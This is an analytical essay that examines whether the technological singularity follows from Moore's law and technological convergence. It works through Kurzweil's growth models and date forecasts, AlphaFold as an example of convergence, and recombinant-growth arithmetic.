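# The technological singularity as an extrapolation of Moore's law and technological convergence: the arguments for and against

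## What the argument claims, and the ideas needed to follow it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for unaided people to follow or predict. Most forecasts of it start from computing power. The amount that a fixed sum of money buys has doubled repeatedly for about a century, and some writers extend that trend until machines match and then surpass the human mind. They add that cheap computing speeds up progress in biology, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules), and that these fields also speed one another up.

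Two authors gave the idea its best-known forms. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if intelligence greater than human arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, expected a "transforming event" in the first half of the twenty-first century. Critics answer that the trend in computing arose from particular conditions, and that extending it beyond them requires a separate argument. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because "Moore's law" and "singularity" each have several meanings, and people who disagree about one of these terms are often using it in different senses.

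### Moore's law

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a magazine article about integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) considers how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each, because more of them share the price of the silicon and its package. Past some point, the factory spoils so many of the more complicated chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number that minimized the cost per component at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. This number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why it would not keep doing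 so for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, Moore drew a line through only five data points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, checked the result in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had indeed doubled about every year, growing some 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Moore divided this growth into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer lines, down from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5, let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these account for a factor of 640, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that waste less of the chip on wiring and on the gaps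 between components.

Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two sources, but it was nearly used up. The densest memory chips were already close to the practical limit, and Moore allowed at most another factor of four from this source. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this version Moore's law, with transistors in place of his "components". He based the new forecast on what had driven the growth and how long each driver could last, rather than extending the curve again.

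Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, coined the name "Moore's law." Chip makers then adopted the law as a target for their engineers, which is why the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its regularity is therefore partly a result of how the industry planned and spent, not just of the properties of silicon.

### Transistors, speed and price

Strictly speaking, Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. Moore discussed their speed separately, in a passage on heat: a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, combined the two. If a chip holds twice as many transistors every two years, and each runs twice as fast because the electrons have less distance to travel, computing power quadruples. This holds only while smaller transistors run faster. The figure of 18 months that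 people often attach to Moore's law comes from a similar combination. David House, an Intel executive, calculated in 1975 that chip performance would double in that time, given more transistors and faster ones.

A third quantity, price-performance, matters most for the singularity argument. It is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys. Price-performance can grow more slowly or more quickly than the transistor count. If a new chip holds twice as many transistors as the old one, runs at the same speed and costs twice as much, price-performance stays the same even though the transistor count has kept pace with Moore's law. If engineers rearrange the same number of transistors so that the machine works on several instructions at once, price-performance rises without any increase in the transistor count.

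Kurzweil prefers price-performance for this reason, and also because it lets him extend the curve back to the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census, long before chips existed. In the same essay he predicted that Moore's law itself would end by 2019. Showing that transistors have stopped shrinking is therefore not enough to refute him. Chip makers could also keep doubling their transistor counts without computing getting cheaper.

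### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

Growth is exponential when its doubling time stays constant. *The Six Epochs* illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday for a few weeks. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered. Kurzweil tells the story to show how late people notice an exponential trend. The story also shows something less convenient for his argument, which is that the pads must stop spreading once they cover the lake. Growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit, follows an S-curve.

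Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so quickly that the formula becomes infinite at a finite date, the vertical limit. The simplest case is a constant divided by the time remaining until that date, which grows without bound as the remaining time approaches zero.

The table follows three invented quantities that all start at 100 and at first grow by 5 per cent a year. The exponential, 100e^(0.05t), keeps that rate for ever. The S-curve, 400/(1 + 3e^(−t/15)), approaches a ceiling of 400. The hyperbola, 2,000/(20 − t), has its vertical limit at year 20.

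| Year (t) | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 5 | 127 | 128 | 133 |
| 10 | 157 | 165 | 200 |
| 15 | 190 | 212 | 400 |
| 19 | 217 | 259 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 223 | 272 | no value |
| 80 | 394 | 5,460 | no value |

For the first five years, ordinary measurement error would hide the differences between the curves. After that, the hyperbola becomes easy to distinguish because its doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half. An S-curve with a high ceiling is hard to tell from an exponential for much longer. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting value, the S-curve is only about 3 per cent below the exponential after five full doublings, and the early data give almost no indication of where the ceiling is.

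Kurzweil claims that computing follows a different curve, double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If a quantity again starts at 100 and grows at 5 per cent a year, but the rate doubles every ten years, it reaches 206 in year 10 and 374 in year 15, close to the hyperbola's 200 and 400. The hyperbola has no value in year 20, but double-exponential growth remains finite at all times. The quantity is 871 in year 20 and passes 5 million by year 40.

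A plain exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But where the knee appears on a graph depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If the axis covers ten times the range, the knee moves to the right. To say when an exponential trend will change the world, one has to choose a threshold from outside the curve, such as the computing power of a human brain.

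### Technological convergence

Technological convergence is the process by which separate technologies come to share tools and speed one another up. Moore described a small example of this sharing in 1965. Engineers had tried several rival ways to miniaturise electronics, including thin films and semiconductor chips, and these approaches "converged so that each borrowed techniques from another". Chip makers put thin-film resistors directly onto their silicon, while advocates of thin films worked out how to attach semiconductor devices to the films.

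In the singularity argument the fields are much further apart: computing, biology, nanotechnology and robotics. The claim is also stronger, since convergence in the full sense requires more than biologists using computers. Better computers must raise the *rate* of progress in biology, and progress in biology must then improve computing. Kurzweil expects this to happen once researchers have worked out how the human brain works and can design machines modelled on it. If the help runs only one way, computing still helps the other fields advance, within their own limits, but there is no feedback loop.

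### Four writers, four singularities

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He named no cause or date. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as a quotation from von Neumann.

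In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence through computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology. He argues that present models of the world will stop working after that point. He thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he would not count as a singularity.

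Kurzweil's singularity is a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and in which people merge with their technology. He is more confident than Vinge that we can reason about what lies beyond it. In *The Six Epochs* he also says that growth rates will stay finite, though they will look vertical to unenhanced people. His claim therefore doesn't include a mathematical singularity (the vertical limit), and a proof that no physical quantity can become infinite would not refute it.

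Some authors merge the terms. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give a single definition for "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity". The two are easier to discuss separately because either could happen without the other. AI systems could improve AI systems at an accelerating rate while hospitals and power stations changed slowly, or technology as a whole could change too fast to follow while people still did the research. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, and described it as a stretch of one exponential curve with no tipping point. That could be true in Kurzweil's sense of "singularity", but it is a contradiction in the mathematical sense.

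### The argument in four premises

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil sets the argument out in steps, but its parts come to this:

1. Computing power per unit of cost keeps growing exponentially or faster.
2. Algorithms turn that power into ability.
3. Problems do not get harder as fast as ability grows.
4. Progress in computing spreads to other technologies, which speed one another up.

Conclusion: progress will outrun human understanding within decades.

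An extrapolation of Moore's law supports at most premise 1. Even for that, someone must also show that more transistors still mean cheaper calculations, and that Moore's forecast, which he made for ten years and corrected when they ended, will hold for several more decades.

Premise 2 is a claim about software. Vinge admitted that he based his dates "largely" on the hardware trend, and he warned that the software would probably take many false starts, so intelligent machines might arrive only after hardware was well past the power of the human brain. Nobody knew how much computing power would match the brain, either. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers could have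 been short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes 20 years and closing the second takes about 66, so the same trend gives forecasts almost half a century apart.

Premise 3 concerns how hard the remaining discoveries are. If researchers become twice as able but the next advance is twice as hard as the last, progress doesn't speed up. Vinge recognized that this might happen in computing. He wrote that if people failed to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

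Premise 4 extends the argument beyond the computer industry, and transistor counts are not direct evidence for or against it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not shorten a clinical trial unless something else connects the two. Vinge needs this premise less than Kurzweil does, because Vinge expects superhuman minds to drive progress in every field once they exist. The premise is nearly indispensable to Kurzweil, who relies on a broad merger of human biology with technology.

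Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the size and shape of the growth, which the premises leave open. If technology as a whole improved by 3 per cent a year, it would double about every 23 years. That is exponential growth, but people could probably keep up with it much as they do now. For technology to outrun them within decades, progress must become fast compared with the time people need to learn and adapt, so its rate must either be high from the start or keep rising. Even an S-curve would be enough if its ceiling were far enough above present abilities and its steep part came soon, so the argument does not need growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

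## Kurzweil's case: the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil begins his defence of premise 1 by claiming that evolution of any kind speeds up, that technology continues biological evolution, and that the falling price of computing is one instance of this acceleration. His basic reason, given in the 2001 essay, is that the products of one stage serve as tools for the next, so the next stage goes faster. The first cells took billions of years to appear. Once DNA provided a way to store successful designs, the main animal body plans needed only tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. People then began to make tools with the help of earlier tools.

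The loop is easy to see in computing. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. By the early 2000s, as Kurzweil explained in a talk published by the online magazine Edge, a designer chose a new machine's high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve intermediate levels of the design.

In a second feedback loop, computers become more cost-effective, so people spend more on improving them. Kurzweil thinks this spending makes the growth rate itself rise. Neither loop removes the physical limits of a particular method, however, so he needs a further claim about what happens when a method reaches those limits.

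### Why integrated circuits come fifth

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a general method of solving a problem, such as making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. If a new paradigm takes over each time an old one levels off, overall growth can stay exponential.

Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing since the 1890 census: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so he could predict that it would end by 2019, when transistor features would be just a few atoms wide, and still expect computing to get cheaper at an increasing rate. Chips were flat, so his candidate for the sixth paradigm was three-dimensional circuitry. He estimated that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would be a million times more powerful than the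 human brain, and he listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as other possibilities.

Kurzweil uses the vacuum tube as his model for how one paradigm gives way to the next. Engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, radio makers were already using transistors, and computer makers switched to them. He adds that when people see the end of a paradigm coming, they put more research into its successor.

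Four such handovers occurred in about a century. Kurzweil assumes that a fifth would arrive in time, and all his forecasts for the years after 2019 depend on that assumption. The pressure he describes explains why people would look for a successor, but it does not guarantee that they will find one that is also cheaper.

Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil answers that technology draws on other resources: the better tools that each generation inherits, and human ingenuity in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but does not expect this limit to be a problem this century. His answer is reasonable for the supply of ideas, but weaker for the cost of turning them into devices.

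### Forty-nine machines

The main evidence is a chart of 49 "famous calculators and computers" that span the twentieth century. For each machine, Kurzweil plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, on a logarithmic scale. The resulting line curves upward, whereas steady exponential growth would produce a straight one. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

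The chart also lets Kurzweil answer Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who regarded Moore's law as just a set of industry expectations and goals. Those expectations can help explain why chips improved on schedule, but they can't explain why calculators improved for half a century before anyone made a chip.

This is fairly strong evidence about the past. The growth is so large that no reasonable correction would remove most of it. The upward bend is less certain, because it depends on which machines someone includes and how they convert the work of a census tabulator and a microprocessor into the same unit. Kurzweil chose famous machines, which are often famous because they were ahead of their time.

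For technology as a whole he has a different kind of evidence. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web against the time that passed before the next one. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen, between the personal computer and the Web. He concludes that the rate of "paradigm shift" now doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A constant ten-year doubling gives nearer fifteen thousand; in the 2001 essay he also expects the acceleration itself to increase.)

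What counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment. Kurzweil tries to address this by combining fifteen lists from different compilers, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste but doesn't remove biases they may share, such as remembering recent events more fully. In any case, his calculations of future computing power don't use the milestones.

### The model

The mathematical appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the two loops into equations. Let V be the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t time. The simplest version has two assumptions:

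V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

According to the first equation, twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power for the same money. According to the second, computers that are twice as powerful add to knowledge twice as fast. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge that already exists, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is proportional to W and grows in the same way, with a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/(c₁c₂). This is ordinary exponential growth.

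Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative, because the effects of independent innovations tend to multiply. If a better circuit and a better processor design each raise speed by some factor, the total speedup is the product of the two factors. The second assumption is harder to defend. It treats c₂ as a constant, so a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. This is premise 3 in mathematical form. If each improvement takes more work than the last, c₂ falls and growth slows.

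To explain the upward bend in the data, the appendix brings in money. Let N be the resources that people devote to computing, and suppose that these grow exponentially on their own:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing the last equation by W shows what has changed. The growth rate of knowledge used to be the constant c₁c₂, and now it is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution is double-exponential growth:

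W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

with W₀ now a constant that fits the curve to its starting level. Kurzweil's earlier attempt at this derivation, in the 2001 essay, went wrong at the last step. It ends with an expression of the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which he calls a double exponential. But that expression equals a^(bct²), and its growth rate rises only in a straight line. The 2005 version repairs the mistake.

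### Why he keeps knowledge finite

If innovations multiply one another, one could argue for a stronger feedback than the model contains. Suppose knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square, dW/dt = W². The solution is W = 1/(T − t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at the date T. Any power of W above 1 also leads to infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil considers this possibility in the appendix and rejects it. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks that the data fit a double exponential. He then offers another route to that curve, by way of network effects. If a network has n users, he reasons, its value to each of them grows with the logarithm of n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. Applied to knowledge, this suggests

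dW/dt = W + W ln W

If u = ln W, the equation becomes du/dt = 1 + u. The logarithm of knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and knowledge itself grows double-exponentially.

The model's result depends heavily on the logarithm. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for computer networks, had proposed that the value of a network grows with n². Kurzweil calls this overstated, since doubling the internet would not double its value to him, and he is probably right about the internet. But with Metcalfe's square in place of the logarithm, the same reasoning would give infinite knowledge at a finite date. This version of the model therefore stays finite because of a judgement about how much people gain from larger networks.

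### The fitted formula

The equations contain constants that nobody can measure directly. For actual dates, Kurzweil fits a curve to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 1900, the exponent on 3.4 is zero, so the bracket is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little more than a day. For 2000, the bracket is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4. For 2023, it is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or about 16.03. The table also gives the doubling time that the formula implies at each date.

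| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.88 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.77 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.70 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.66 |

Kurzweil summarises data up to 2000 and then assumes that the growth rate will go on rising as it did before. This assumption affects the far dates much more than the near ones. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2026 rather than 2023, and 10²⁶ in 2066 rather than 2049.

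The fitted formula also disagrees with the model that is supposed to explain it. In the model, the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending on computing, while in the formula it rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The 2005 book expects annual spending on computation to grow from more than $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is close to 10 per cent a year. At that pace, the model's growth rate would double about every seven or eight years, compared with every 57 years in the formula. Feedback between spending and growth may well explain why growth sped up, but the model greatly overstates the acceleration, so the formula is better read as a curve fitted to data than as a consequence of the law.

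The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, even on Kurzweil's own account. In the book's closing pages, *Epilogue* (2005), he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2131. His argument from finite matter and energy therefore counts against the double exponential as well as the hyperbola, although the double exponential reaches the limit later.

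### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil uses the computing capacity of the human brain as the threshold for dating his predictions. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for one that follows the details of every neuron and connection. With the lower figure, the formula gives a date of around 2023 for when $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain, and around 2037 for when one cent does. He counts the human race as ten billion brains, which together need 10²⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 buys that capacity around 2049.

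Kurzweil argues that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter, because even a large one shifts the date by only a few years. This is correct within his formula, where taking 10¹⁹ instead of 10¹⁶ moves the date from 2023 to about 2031. But the shift is small only because growth in the formula is so fast. With slower doublings, the same error would move the date much further.

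In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also assumes that the calculations to count from 2000 on are the simple ones of a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected neurons. He takes these to be at least 100 times cheaper than the calculations of an ordinary processor, and estimates that this factor is worth about six years.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. He first gave this date in 1999. The formula alone doesn't yield it, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs suitable software. Kurzweil calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and in an interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, he described the software as the more controversial part. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his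 argument that the software will be ready. On this account, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain data were growing about as fast, and working models followed closely behind the data, so researchers would soon understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never converts this progress into years or compares it with the progress of hardware. The 2029 date therefore depends on an assumption that the software will be ready on time.

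AI Impacts also set out the steps that lead to 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will then be spending about $1 trillion a year on computation, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶.
3. That equals the capacity of all living human brains, but Kurzweil does not yet count it as a singularity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This he counts as the singularity.

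The figures in steps 1 and 4 don't match Kurzweil's own formula. It reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026, well before the early 2030s given in step 1, and 10²⁶ in late 2048. For 2045 it gives about a fortieth of the amount in step 4, enough for new machines with about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains.

That discrepancy matters much less than the choice of threshold. AI Impacts ask why machines a billion times more powerful would transform the world in the 2040s if, in the early 2030s, each year's new machines could equal the whole human race without doing so. Kurzweil's reason is that the earlier change would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. The factor of a billion can be read as a safety margin, large enough that something drastic must surely have happened by then. On that reading, 2045 is closer to a latest date than to a best guess, provided that the hardware trend continues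 and the software is adequate. But the price of computing gives no reason to choose a billion rather than a thousand, and the date depends on that choice as much as on the trend. Raw computing capacity would also not transform human life by itself, so Kurzweil adds three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045. He repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. He still expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits.

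Kurzweil has narrowed the law over time. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In the introduction to his 2024 book, he states it for information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

Kurzweil's curve has changed more. In 2001 he presented it as a surprise that the logarithmic chart did not show a straight line. The new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line". He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which works out at one doubling every sixteen months. In the 2005 book he contrasted the slow growth of mammalian brains with computers that doubled in capacity "roughly" every year. In 2024 he repeats the comparison but gives the doubling time as sixteen months.

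Little acceleration remains over the longer run either. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, Kurzweil says a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and half a trillion 85 years later. That is 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months on average, compared with one every sixteen months recently. After a century in which the doubling time fell from three years to one, it has barely changed.

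He may also have lowered his threshold. In a Science Friday radio interview about the book, he said he had figured that matching human beings would take "about a trillion calculations per second". Taken literally, this is a ten-thousandth of the 2005 estimate. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, in which case $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵, a tenth of the 2005 estimate. The remark was spoken and is probably too imprecise to rely on.

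The straighter line barely delays the hardware for 2029 but delays the hardware for 2045 by decades. If a dollar bought half a trillion calculations per second in 2024 and that amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the 2005 estimate for a human brain, in about 2030. It won't buy 10²⁶ until about 2074. In 2045, a trillion dollars' worth of new machines would have roughly 280 times the capacity of all human brains, rather than the billion times in the original argument. Kurzweil could still defend 2045 with a lower threshold, higher spending or better algorithms, but the price trend he now reports no longer supports that date by his 2005 reasoning.

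## The case from converging technologies

Kurzweil expects each of his three revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, to supply something the others lack. Genetics comes first, since biologists can already read genes and have begun to rewrite them. But a redesigned cell still consists of proteins, which limits its speed and strength. Nanotechnology would let engineers build with stronger materials, molecule by molecule. It would also provide robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries and record what the neurons do. Researchers could use those recordings to copy the brain's methods in machines. Kurzweil mainly uses "robotics" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to human intelligence. Such machines would then advance the first two revolutions by designing better medicines and better nanotechnology.

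Kurzweil uses the same acceleration to answer experts who say a technology is far off. In the 2001 essay, he recalls a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating machines at the nanometre scale would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought that was about right at the 2001 rate of progress, but he believed the rate doubled every decade, so he expected the work to take only 25 years. (A constant ten-year doubling gives about 30.) His estimate assumes that nanotechnology speeds up as fast as technology in general, and no machine of the kind he meant is in use in 2026.

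*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002), a report for the US government, made a case for the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its main argument was that proteins, chip features and the working parts of nerve cells are all small enough to measure in nanometres, so the same instruments can help people study and build all of them. Roco and Bainbridge hoped that within about twenty years there would be direct links between brains and machines, and bodies that doctors could repair more easily. They also asked the government to make the combined field a research priority, so they evidently didn't expect convergence to happen without support.

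More recent versions of the case rely mainly on AI. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk to business economists, Oettl (2026) calls AI a "meta-technology", a technology for producing new technologies. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes AI will compress the twenty-first century's progress in biology into five to ten years. Oettl is more cautious about the size of the gains, but thinks even a fraction of them would be transformational.

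### How one field speeds up another

The simplest mechanism for convergence is a shared tool. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) gives the microscope and X-ray crystallography as older examples of instruments that sped up discovery. Graphics processors are a newer example. Engineers designed them for video games, and AI researchers now train models on them.

People can turn some laboratory problems into computations. According to Oettl, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives three conditions for AI to do this well: too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a way to simulate it. The layout of a computer chip meets all three, and AI now does in hours what used to take months. With software, the testing also happens on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle of design and testing thousands of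 times without waiting for anything physical.

Falling input costs work differently, since nobody needs a new idea. When reading DNA becomes cheap, biologists run experiments they already wanted to run but could not afford.

The last mechanism is recombination. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the aeroplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Every successful invention becomes a part that people can use in later ones, whereas a cheaper input or a better instrument may bring only a single gain. Mathematical arguments for runaway progress therefore rely mostly on recombination.

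### From DNA sequencing to protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, finding one shape could take a laboratory months or years. AI can now predict many of them in seconds, and how this came about is probably the best example of convergence.

Modern DNA sequencing machines photograph huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and software pieces them together, so sequencing gained from better cameras, chips and algorithms as well as better chemistry. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving roughly every fourteen months.

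Cheap DNA sequencing then filled databases with billions of protein sequences, since a gene's DNA specifies the order of amino acids in its protein. Many of these sequences are versions of the same protein from different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they often change together from one version to another, so a program that compares enough versions can infer which parts of the chain lie close together.

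The sequences alone did not show the proteins' shapes, so DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures between 1971 and 2020. The training ran on chips that Google had designed for neural networks of all kinds, and the system used a technique that other researchers had developed for translating languages. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

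Hardly anyone who designed those chips or worked on translation software was trying to solve protein folding, so this case is strong evidence that distant fields can help one another. But the archive took half a century of laboratory work, and problems without such an archive will be harder to turn into computation. Kurzweil's argument also requires biology to improve computing in return. Computing has helped biology a great deal, but better knowledge of protein shapes has so far done little to improve computers.

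### The arithmetic of recombination

A set of n technologies has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of technologies roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If inventors may combine any two or more of them, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible combinations, and each additional technology at least doubles that number.

| Technologies | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
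| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

Patents are better evidence that people invent by combining technologies than that this process is accelerating. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites evidence that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. However, *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) found that patents have made fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. Both can be true, since a patent can be the first to combine three technologies even if earlier patents had already connected each pair. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes a study in which combinations continued to multiply while the supply of basic building blocks slowed markedly.

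Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this arithmetic. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to obtain new ones. A later essay by Clancy, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, explains the model with invented numbers. Start with 100 ideas, test every pair, and suppose that 1 per cent of the pairs yield a useful new idea. Then add the new ideas to the stock and test all the pairs that nobody has tried yet. Rounding down each time gives the following:

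| Round | Ideas in stock | Untested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

For the first few rounds the stock grows by roughly half each time, and an observer could easily mistake the growth for exponential. In the last round shown, the stock grows more than ninefold. The success rate stays at 1 per cent throughout, so the acceleration comes entirely from the number of pairs.

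### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how quickly people or nature move into it. If M is the number of things that exist at step t, the number at the next step is

M(t + 1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

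Here μ is the fraction of existing things that disappear at each step, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that succeed. The sum runs from i = 2 to M. If the success rate is α for combinations of every size, the sum becomes α(2^M − M − 1), which is α times the last column of the first table. If α = 1, μ = 0 and M starts at 2, then M grows to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸.

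Because each step adds a finite number, this stepwise version never becomes infinite, but the continuous version does. Each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so the wait for the next new thing is at most half as long as the last. Waits of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many additions fit into twice the first wait.

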